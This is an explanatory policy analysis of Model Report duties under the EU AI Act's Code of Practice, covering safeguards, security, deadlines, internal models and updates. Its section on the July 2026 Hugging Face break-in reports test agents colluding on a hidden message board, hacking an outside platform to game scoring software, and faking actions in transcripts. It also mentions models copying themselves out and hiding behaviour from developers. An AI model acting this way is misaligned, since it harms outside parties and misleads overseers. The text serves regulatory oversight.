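The report must describe every safety measure the company uses for the model. These might include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting some capabilities to vetted users. The company must show that the measures are appropriate for the way it releases the model, including that they are robust enough against people who try to defeat them. For example, a filter on the company's own servers offers no protection if anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

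The company also has to state each measure's limitations. The Code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot. The model may have learned to avoid only the behaviour its developers can recognise. A list of such weaknesses would help attackers, which is one reason to expect much less detail in public documents.

### Security against theft

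Safeguards on a model's behaviour are of little use if someone steals the model and removes them. The company must therefore state its Security Goal, meaning the attackers it intends to keep out, and describe its security measures and how they meet the goal.

The Code requires the goal to cover, at minimum, hostile non-government groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing tools, but no inside access. The goal must also cover insiders, including AI models, since a model could in principle copy itself out of the company's systems. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but it requires the goal to include "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects a government to try to steal its model must plan for that.

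An appendix lists the standard measures, such as a register of every copy of the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments for running the model. A company may replace any of these measures, but it must then justify in the report how the alternative achieves the same objective. The report must also describe how far the company's security matches international standards or other guidance, such as the research organisation RAND's report on securing model weights.

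The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. It also stops applying once the company publishes the model's parameters.

### Plans for the next six months

The company also describes in the report, at a high level, the techniques and resources it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems. It must say how future versions and more advanced models may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave, and what new safeguards it plans for them.

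The AI Office can use the company's development plans to check the safety margin in its justification. If the margin allows for only a small rise in hacking ability but the company plans extensive further training on security tasks, the two parts of the report are inconsistent. The Code's recitals acknowledge that such plans may change, so a company does not break its promise merely by departing from them. An official might still want to know why a forecast was wrong, particularly if a model turned out more capable than expected.

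### What outsiders must contribute

Under the Code, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The second applies if the company looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified those it identified, but could not appoint anyone suitable. The report must justify whichever exception the company uses. A company that uses the second must also account for the extra uncertainty from the lack of independent evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

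If outsiders did take part, the company must attach any "available" reports from them, subject to existing confidentiality agreements, and explain why it chose those evaluators. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, have adequate information security, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. They keep control over publishing their findings, and the company does not endorse a report by attaching it. The obligation to attach reports does not require evaluators to write any, so a company could have used outside testers and have little from them to attach.

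Independence is harder to establish than expertise. The Code's definition rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid offending it. In July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposed scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, records that the experts asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The system could eventually give companies a clearer standard for explaining their choice of evaluator.

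The Office is also considering closer access through "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside the company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invites experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. Its questions include when a company may redact or delay the evaluators' findings, and whether evaluators should state in their reports if the missing material affects the conclusions. The answers would also be useful for the ordinary reports companies attach under Measure 7.4.

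The rules for security reviews are looser. The company must attach available reports from independent security reviewers, but the Code calls for such reviews mainly where a company's own expertise is inadequate. If there were no reviews, Measure 7.4 doesn't require the company to explain why. The AI Office may still be able to get an explanation, because Measure 7.3 requires a company to justify any departure from the listed security measures, and the list includes regular outside reviews "as appropriate".

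### Why biological risk results are hard to compare

The AI Office would benefit from knowing which company's model poses the greatest biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that this is difficult to determine because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The Code gives them considerable discretion over all three.

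Companies have good reasons to introduce new tests as models outgrow old ones, but changing the tests makes it harder to compare even one company's models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-sciences research, lists eight biological and chemical tests, from troubleshooting virology experiments to predicting whether a coronavirus can enter cells. The system card for GPT-6.2, published within weeks, included Bio-Probe and other tests that are not on that list. Comparing models from rival companies is even harder if each company designs its own tests.

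GovAI identifies two other problems. First, most evaluations examine a model as the company releases it to the general public. They less consistently cover other arrangements that could change the risk, such as "trusted access" programmes for selected users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes one such programme, through which eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September to use its specialised life-sciences model. A company might reasonably loosen some refusals for vetted scientists, but then the risk depends heavily on how well it vets them. Second, the AI Office has limited insight into how companies monitor and respond to worrying biological findings, both before and after release.

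The study makes nine recommendations and prioritises five areas: standardised reporting of biological uplift by companies, evaluation of trusted-access programmes, reporting on how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, a named response for each capability threshold, and processes for monitoring and reporting problems after release. The Code already requires some of this in general terms, and GovAI presents its recommendations as a way to meet those requirements, though some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

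A standard format would be particularly useful for uplift because the headline figure depends heavily on the study's design. Suppose two companies each report that their model doubles people's success rate. In one study, beginners wrote plans for growing a virus, and the comparison group could use a search engine. In the other, biology graduates did the work in a laboratory, and the comparison group had last year's model. The two figures would be barely comparable. A common format would have to record at least who took part, what they tried to do, how long they had, what help the comparison group got and how the researchers measured success.

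The same set of rules provides a precedent. In November 2025, the Commission issued a template for incident reports, with fields that follow the Code's requirements (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). For uplift, the Office could also draw on work elsewhere. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft on this subject to public comment in November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; "SI" is the US government's new term for AI). An international network that includes the EU has completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

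A shared format would still leave companies to decide which tests to run and when to stop. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that these decisions shape a model's safety profile but that companies do not have to disclose them as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The complaint is only partly right for signatories. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe each test but not to explain why they chose it over another, but the Code separately requires them to keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessment, which the AI Office can request.

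The Office could avoid much of the problem by running the same tests on every company's models, and it has begun to commission some. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Office, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so its recommendations on biological reporting come from an organisation that also works for the regulator.

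## When must the AI Office receive the report?

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. Measure 7.7 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, allows the company to do this through a public link or through a secure channel that the Office specifies. The full report describes the weaknesses of the company's safeguards, so most companies will presumably choose the secure channel. The Code gives the Office no power to approve the release, so a company does not have to wait for an answer and could submit the report and release the model on the same day.

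Updates to the report are due within five business days after the company confirms them. An update is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance rules require.

### The delay of up to 15 business days

To make releases easier, the Code lets a signatory deliver the full report up to 15 business days late on two conditions. The Office must believe that the company is acting in good faith, and the company must send an interim Model Report "without delay".

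The interim report contains the company's reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). It leaves out the description of the model and its intended behaviour, the test results and samples, the safeguards and security measures, the six-month plan, and the outside evaluators' reports. For up to three weeks, the Office may have the company's argument without most of the evidence. An official might read that a model is safely below the company's limit for hacking ability but have no test records to check.

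The Code does not define good faith or explain whether a company must ask for the delay in advance. The European Commission promised in its FAQ that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not implemented every commitment immediately, but only for the year to 2 August 2026. A company that wants the extra time would now be wise to contact the Office before release, because if the Office refuses the delay after release, the report will already be late.

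Even if it delays the report, the company must complete the risk assessment before release. Commitment 7 also requires it to create the report "before placing a model on the market". Read strictly, this means the report must exist on release day and the company may use the extra days only for approvals and delivery. But it would be odd to require an interim report that omits so much if the full report were already finished, so the drafters probably expected some companies to still be writing it.

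### A calendar for one release

The AI Office should first learn of a model from the provider's notification to the Commission under Article 52(1) of the Act, long before the Model Report arrives. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise providers to estimate the computing power before they start the large training run that builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training has not begun. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

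The company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

Suppose a company estimated on 3 August 2026 that training a model would cross the threshold, and it plans to release the model on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Date | What the company must have done |
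|---|---|
| 17 August 2026 | Notified the Commission |
| 14 September 2026 | Confirmed its Framework, if it sent the notification on 17 August |
| 15 February 2027 | Confirmed its Framework, however late it sent the notification |
| 1 March 2027 | Given the AI Office the full Model Report, or an interim one |
| 22 March 2027 | Given the AI Office the full report, if it used the whole delay |

The February deadline matters only if the company notifies the Commission after 18 January, for example because extra training unexpectedly pushes the model over the threshold. Otherwise the four-week deadline comes first. A company that has already filed for an earlier model will usually have a confirmed Framework and only needs to keep it up to date.

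Testing takes longer than filing. If the company allows the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, it has to start by 1 February to finish by the last working day before the launch.

### Too early or too late?

A developer could object that reporting before release slows it down. It may still be adjusting the model in the final days, and each change can make some of the report's figures out of date. The people who understand the tests well enough to write them up are also running them. A competitor that has not signed the Code can launch without filing anything. Meta made a broader version of this complaint when it refused to sign.

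Complying with the filing rule probably takes a company little extra time. The company has to test the model and decide whether the risks are acceptable anyway, it can refer to information it has already sent, and it can use the permitted delay if the report is late. A developer with a tight schedule has more reason to complain about the weeks of testing, but dropping the report would not shorten them.

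Critics can make the opposite objection, that if the AI Office receives the report on release day, it cannot act before the public has the model. If the company uses the full delay, people may have been using the model for three weeks before an official sees the test results.

One reply is that the Office has earlier sources of information. Besides the notification, it receives the Framework, which must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the Commission encourages informal cooperation during training and expects providers of models with systemic risk to approach the Office themselves. The other reply is that the Commission can still order a company to restrict or withdraw a model after release.

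Both replies work reasonably well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, where the company can add a filter or switch the model off. They are much weaker for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. The critics are right that a report submitted on the day of such a release comes too late to prevent much.

It would help if the company sent the interim report as soon as it had judged the risks acceptable, perhaps a week or two before launch. This would add little work, though the Office would need enough people to read the report in time. In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

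### What counts as placing a model on the market

All of these deadlines depend on when the company places the model on the market. Under the Act, that happens when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include offering the model through an API or cloud service, building it into a web chatbot or mobile app, and copying it onto a customer's own computers.

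The definition and these examples don't set a minimum number of customers or require a public launch. A paid preview for a dozen European companies would therefore very likely trigger the filing, as would a free trial open to EU users. The company could not wait to file until it declares the model "generally available". Giving the model to outside evaluators solely for safety testing is different, because the company is not supplying it for commercial use.

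A preview limited to customers outside the EU does not place the model on the EU market, but one of those customers might build the model into a product and sell it in the EU. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, the guidelines then treat the model as placed on the market at that point, and its developer as the provider, unless the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU. A company that runs a preview only in the United States may therefore owe a Model Report earlier than it planned if its terms lack that exclusion.

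A company also places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own product and sells only the product. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this rule, from Recital 97 of the Act, "rather hidden but significant" and criticises the guidelines for quoting it without explaining its limits.

A later version of a model does not necessarily need a new report, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, even after release. If a provider further trains a model already on sale and launches the result under a new name, it would normally have to update the existing report instead of writing another.

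According to the Commission's FAQ, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Suppose a company never sells a model but uses it to check every answer its public chatbot gives. If the chatbot cannot safely operate without those checks, the company would have to submit a report on the model. It would also have to submit one if it used the model to decide which applicants to hire in Dublin, but probably not if staff used it only to summarise their meetings.

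### Strong models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their best models internally before they release them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It also cites METR's estimate that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

Some models may never be released. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills also links unreleased models to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so an unreleased model can do harm outside the company that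 built it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Signatories must judge the risks acceptable even for models that they only develop or use themselves, and their Frameworks must take into account the models they are developing or using. But Measure 7.7 ties the filing deadline to a model's release on the market, so a model that is never released there has no deadline. A recital in the Code calls for interpreting every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but this can hardly supply a filing date that the text lacks.

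A company therefore must submit a report on an unreleased model only if its internal use counts as placing the model on the market. Under the guidelines, this depends largely on whether the use is essential to a product or service. If the model answers the hardest questions from paying customers, that use is clearly essential. If it writes code and training data for the next public chatbot, this is less clear. The company could argue that it would have built the chatbot anyway, only more slowly, but that argument weakens as more of the development work depends on the model.

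Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal but let outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics. A company that sold such a product in the EU would probably have to submit a Model Report, even if customers could not use the model directly.

Pistillo makes a broader argument for covering internal use, in three steps:

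- Companies usually build an internal model into a larger system, such as a coding agent with access to tools and the company's own software.
- Under the Act, a provider puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
- Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

On this view, a company might owe a report as soon as it gives an internal coding agent to staff in an EU office. But the same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital, the obligations should "in any case" not apply to these models, which suggests that the exemption overrides the rule about systems. If so, whether the company owes a report still depends on whether the use is essential.

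Companies might also rely on the Act's exemption for models they develop and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow and compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. By analogy, a model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a frontier model that speeds up work on the next commercial release would not.

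Pistillo nevertheless considers the question open. The AI Act does not clearly cover internal models, unlike California's SB 53, which requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to clarify providers' duties during development but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

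The AI Office may still learn that a held-back model exists. The guidelines call for notification before training, but the FAQ refers to models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that never intended to release its model might argue that it need not notify anyone. The Model Report on one of the company's public models is a more dependable source. That report's six-month plan must mention any use of other AI models in further development, so an official could learn from it that the company already uses a much stronger model internally. But the plan need only be a high-level description, and the company would not have to attach the stronger model's test results.

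## What changes force an update?

A signatory must keep a Model Report up to date after the model's release. Measure 7.6 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires an update if the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The need for an update therefore doesn't depend only on how much the model has changed. The justification may survive a big change if the original safety margin allowed for it. A model that hasn't changed at all may need an updated report because someone has found a way past its safeguards.

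The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the failure conditions that the company listed in its own report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
- The way people use the model, or the software they build it into, has changed materially or will do so.
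- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one. (A near miss could have become a serious incident but did not.)
- The evidence no longer holds up, because the tests have become a poor guide to behaviour outside the laboratory, much better tests have appeared, or something else suggests that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

To update the report, the company must repeat the full risk assessment, although it may reuse any parts that are still appropriate. It must also bring all the required contents up to date and include a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed, with a version number and a date.

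Companies must monitor each model while it is on the market, partly to find out whether its report needs an update. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find flaws, and searching known malware for signs of the model's use. Companies must also run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of extra training, and test more thoroughly if the results are worrying.

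### When the update is due

A company that deliberately changes a model must finish both the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version on the market. It then has five business days from confirming the update to give the AI Office access, so the Office may receive the update after customers receive the new version. For example, a company that confirmed an update on Friday 5 March 2027 and released the changed model the following Monday could deliver the update as late as Friday 12 March. The 15-day delay is available for updates on the same conditions as for first reports.

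If a problem emerges without any deliberate change, the company should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for one. The Code does not give a number of days, and new tests alone could take a month. If the risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to act without waiting for the update, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. If the problem is a serious incident, a separate incident report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

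There is also a regular deadline. If a model is among the company's most capable on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It does not have to do so if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update;
- the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month; or
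- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The exception for unchanged models does not include the word "materially", so, read literally, even a minor change ends it. A company that made a dozen small adjustments, none important enough to require an update, would still have to account for them in the next six-monthly report. The Code does not specify what happens to the exception for an upcoming release if the launch is delayed, but the company could hardly keep relying on the exception once it knew that the new model was more than a month away.

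### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a company do less work on a model that seems no riskier than one already assessed, which the Code calls a "safe reference model". The company compares the two separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for less work on biological risk but not on cyber offence.

A reference model must meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report. Second, the signatory knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for other models if the signatory has the parameters and everything else needed for a full assessment. Third, there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks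 are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The company foresees no materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
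- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

A company that passes these tests must still file a Model Report that justifies the comparison, and update the report if something undermines its case for accepting the risks. It no longer needs independent outsiders to evaluate the model for that risk, and it no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company does not have to publish a summary of the report either.

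This mainly helps companies that release smaller or cheaper versions alongside their flagship model. A new flagship will usually fail the benchmark test because it will nearly always score higher than its predecessor.

If companies could chain comparisons, the allowance for minor gains could let a large gain through without outside evaluation. Suppose each of ten successive models scored two points higher than the last on a biology benchmark, and each used its predecessor as the reference. The tenth would score 20 points above the original. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but its wording suggests that a similarly safe model can't serve as the reference for the next one. A reference model must have completed the *full* assessment unless it predates the Code, and the Code describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of it. On that reading, a company has to compare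 every model in the series with the one it fully assessed.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it had skipped. That is a long time if the reference model turned out to be dangerous, but such a discovery would often also undermine the case for the safety of the model that relied on it. The company would then have to update that model's report within a reasonable time, even if the six months had not run out.

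### Fine-tuning, new tools and more computing power

A company can change a model's risks without training a new one, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a narrow set of examples. Orrick notes that under the Commission's guidelines, another business that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. This threshold does not apply to the original provider, so a signatory cannot skip an update merely because its fine-tune used far less.

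The size of a fine-tune is a poor guide to its effect. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly had a material impact on a model's capabilities, although the data set was not particularly large and the computing power was far less than a third of the original. A company that fine-tunes a model to write in a bank's house style probably won't need to update its Model Report, but one that fine-tunes a model on thousands of solved hacking problems probably will, and it must finish the update before release. When the effect is uncertain, a quick run of the relevant tests should help determine it.

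Suppose a company tested a model only as a chatbot and now wants to add a tool that lets it run commands on a computer. The tool may not add to the model's knowledge of hacking, but it lets the model act on that knowledge, so the old test results are weak evidence about the new risk. The company would almost certainly have to update the report before adding the tool. It would be in a better position if it had originally tested the model with similar tools, as the Code requires for any use the company plans or is considering.

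A customer can also make an update necessary by connecting the model to a new tool. If the report assumed that nobody would connect the model to automated laboratory equipment and a customer then does so, the assumption is now false, even though the company has not changed anything. The company has a reasonable time after it finds out to update the report. If the customer runs the model on its own computers, the company may take a while to find out.

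More computing power can also make a model more dangerous without changing its parameters, because the model can reason for longer or make more attempts. In the earlier cyber example, the company multiplied an upper estimate of 20 hours by a safety margin of 1.5 to get 30 hours, which was below its limit of 40. The company now wants to sell a mode with ten times as much computing power per task. If new tests raise the upper estimate to 28 hours, the same margin gives 42 hours, so the justification fails and the company can't offer the mode until it has found another way to make the risk acceptable.

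If the estimate rises only to 22 hours, the result is 33, which is below the 40-hour limit, so the argument still holds. The company could reasonably treat the change as immaterial and describe it in the next six-monthly update. With the new 28-hour estimate, however, the company should not compare that figure directly with the limit and declare the mode safe. That would use up the margin on an increase the company chose, when the margin was meant to cover errors and improvements by outside users.

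### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident involving one company's models may require other companies to update their reports. Whether it does depends heavily on the details, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to trick the scoring software. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. On 11 July, one agent ran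 its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

About 95% of the agents used a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally screen for hacking.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the AI Act and note that OpenAI disclosed it to European regulators. An incident report does not replace an update to a Model Report, though. For any Model Report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the incident involved the model itself, so similarity is not an issue. Whether an update was due depends mainly on what the report had argued:

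- If the case on cyber offence relied on the filters, the incident does not refute it. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate this.
- If the case on loss of control assumed that the model would stay within its assigned task, the incident contradicts it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be out of scope.
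- If the report had already allowed for such behaviour, there was less reason to update it. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.
- If the company's tests relied on records of what agents did, it would need to check those records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked actions, although all the fakes METR found were small trials.

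On these facts, an update to the loss-of-control part was very probably due, unless the report had been unusually frank about the problem beforehand.

It is harder to say when the reasonable time began. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI therefore knew no later than 21 July. But it told METR that on 26 June a model had first gained administrator access to the software repository behind the message board. That earlier event might itself count as a near miss.

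The research model matters for OpenAI's other reports if it was a "similar model". The Code defines this as a model with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, judged by what the signatory knows from public or private information. Whether OpenAI used the research model to produce training data for its commercial models would be important, because those models might then pick up the same tendencies. METR's investigation did not cover this, but OpenAI would know.

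MLex (2026) reports a dispute over whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers a model that escapes its test environment. The answer could determine whether the Act applied to the research model. It matters much less for a report on a model already on sale, because the Code also requires an update when developments "for other reasons" suggest that an assessment is materially inaccurate.

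Other developers had to ask whether their own models were similar to OpenAI's, and they could not easily dismiss the possibility. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic had reported agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A rival could investigate by giving a group of its own agents impossible tasks and a shared software repository. If the agents worked together to cheat, and the company's report had assumed that they would not, the company would need to update the report. If they did not, the company would have a good reason to leave the report unchanged and some evidence to show the AI Office.

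### Who decides what is material?

Whether a company must update its report often depends on the word "materially", which the Code does not define. The company is the first to interpret it, and has an incentive to decide that a change is immaterial, because an update may take weeks of testing and delay a launch. The company does not have to report that decision to the AI Office. Martino Lena argues more broadly that the Office is enforcing rules based on definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies.

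The main reply is that the failure conditions in the company's own report already restrict its discretion. The six-month rule also limits the damage from a wrong judgement, because a change the company wrongly dismissed in January should still appear in a report by July. Outside evaluators are a further check. The Code requires companies to give them access to most models after release and generally bars companies from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A company would struggle to claim it was unaware of a published flaw.

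The wording also gives companies less freedom than the complaint implies. "Reasonable grounds" is an objective standard, so it applies even if a company sincerely fails to see a problem that any competent developer would see. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of another commitment in the Code, interprets unclear terms by their ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. In the surrounding text, Measure 1.3 makes an incident a reason to reassess the company-wide Framework only if it is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 7.6 does not attach that condition to incidents, which suggests that a company should update a Model Report on weaker evidence.

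The same study also considers proportionality, which favours companies to some extent. Requiring a full reassessment after every near miss at a rival would make little sense, and the Code's recitals call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

It also matters who makes the judgement inside the company. A company can meet the Code's rules on responsibility by putting an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. That person would have less to lose from an update than the head of the product, though they would still work for the same company.

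These limits are weakest when the failure conditions are vague, or when an older model no longer gets six-monthly updates. In those cases the AI Office would have to notice the problem itself, and The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the responsible unit had 36 people.

### When new versions appear every few months

A developer that releases a better model every three months will rarely reach the six-month deadline with its flagship model. Each release requires a risk assessment, whether the company has to write a new Model Report or update the existing one, and the AI Office gets new information more than twice a year.

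Twenty business days of testing is manageable with releases every three months, since it takes up about a third of the time between them. With monthly releases, it would take up nearly all of that time. A company that releases this often would have to rely heavily on earlier results or design its original tests to cover the next few versions as well. The second approach seems better for safety, because a company that has already tested a model with more tools and computing power than it currently offers can add some of them later without undermining its safety argument.

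When a company makes small, frequent changes to a model, the right comparison is between the current model and the model as the company last assessed it. The test under Measure 7.6 is whether the justification in the report still holds, and that justification rests on the earlier model. If five weekly adjustments each add three points to a hacking score, each may look trivial, but the total increase of 15 points could well be material.

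The six-month update rule covers only a company's most capable models, so older models can fall outside it. Suppose a company releases a model in January and a much stronger one in April, but keeps selling the first because it is cheaper. By July the first model is probably no longer among the company's most capable, so no six-monthly update is due, even if it has more users than ever. Attackers have had longer to find ways around its safeguards, and customers may have connected it to tools that did not exist in January. The company must still monitor the model and update its report if the justification in it no longer holds, but it has no fixed date by which it must check this and tell the AI Office. A future version of the Code could close this gap by applying the six-month rule to a company's most widely used models as well.

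## What may be withheld, and who may read the report?

A signatory must give the AI Office its complete Model Report and any updates to it. Measure 7.7 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires access "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws" that apply to the company. A signatory therefore cannot withhold information from the Office to protect commercial secrets.

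A recital in the Code preserves confidentiality obligations, including commercial ones, "to the extent required by Union law". This would probably not help a company withhold its own trade secrets, because EU law allows it to keep them secret but does not require it to. The recital could apply to other people's information, however. If a record of the model's behaviour contained a customer's medical details, data-protection law might well require the company to remove them before filing.

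The Code expressly allows redactions in serious incident reports when they are needed to comply with other EU law. These reports describe real victims, so they are more likely than laboratory test results to contain personal data. The rule is strictest for the Framework, which the AI Office must receive unredacted, with no stated exception for national security.

The ban on redactions applies only to what the company has written, and the Code lets the company describe some things at a high level. A company that wants to protect a new architecture can describe it in two general paragraphs and redact nothing. To learn more, the Office would have to ask for the detailed description that the company keeps under Measure 10.1.

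### The national security exception

The exception applies only when a law requires the redaction. An official's informal request is not enough, and neither is a law that merely permits secrecy. But the Code does not limit the exception to the laws of EU countries, so a US company can rely on US law, just as Mistral AI can rely on French law.

At least three sets of US rules could be relevant:

- The Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to people who are not entitled to receive it.
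- The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private company produced the data. A company that tests whether its model can help design such a weapon might therefore obtain results that it cannot legally send to Brussels.
- Export controls restrict the sending of some technical information abroad. It is less clear that these count as "national security laws", since they also serve foreign policy. The government can also license an export, and the Code does not say whether a company must apply for a licence before it redacts.

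The US government now has more opportunities to produce secret findings about commercial models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that calls for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what secrecy terms apply to the tests.

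We can therefore only infer that a company could keep the results of a classified government test out of its Model Report. The inference seems sound if the government has classified the results and the law bars the company from sharing them with foreign officials. If the company never received the results, it has nothing to redact. A confidentiality agreement with a testing agency would not alone meet the wording of Measure 7.7, although the Code separately allows for such agreements for the reports of independent outside evaluators.

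A company must report its own tests even if a government has also tested the model in secret. The methods the Code lists include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are tests on harmless tasks that require similar knowledge to the classified ones. The company would have to report those results in full unless a national security law covered them too. It must also say whether government input informed its decision to release the model, which it can often do without revealing what the government found.

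The Code does not specify who decides whether a redaction is justified. The company makes the first judgement, and an official who cannot see the missing passage will struggle to dispute it. The Code also does not require the company to mark where it removed text, identify the law it relies on or state whether the missing material affects its conclusions. The AI Office could reasonably ask for all of this. If a company's case for accepting a risk depended on results that the Office could not see, the Office would have good reason to ask for other evidence.

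### How the law protects a filed report

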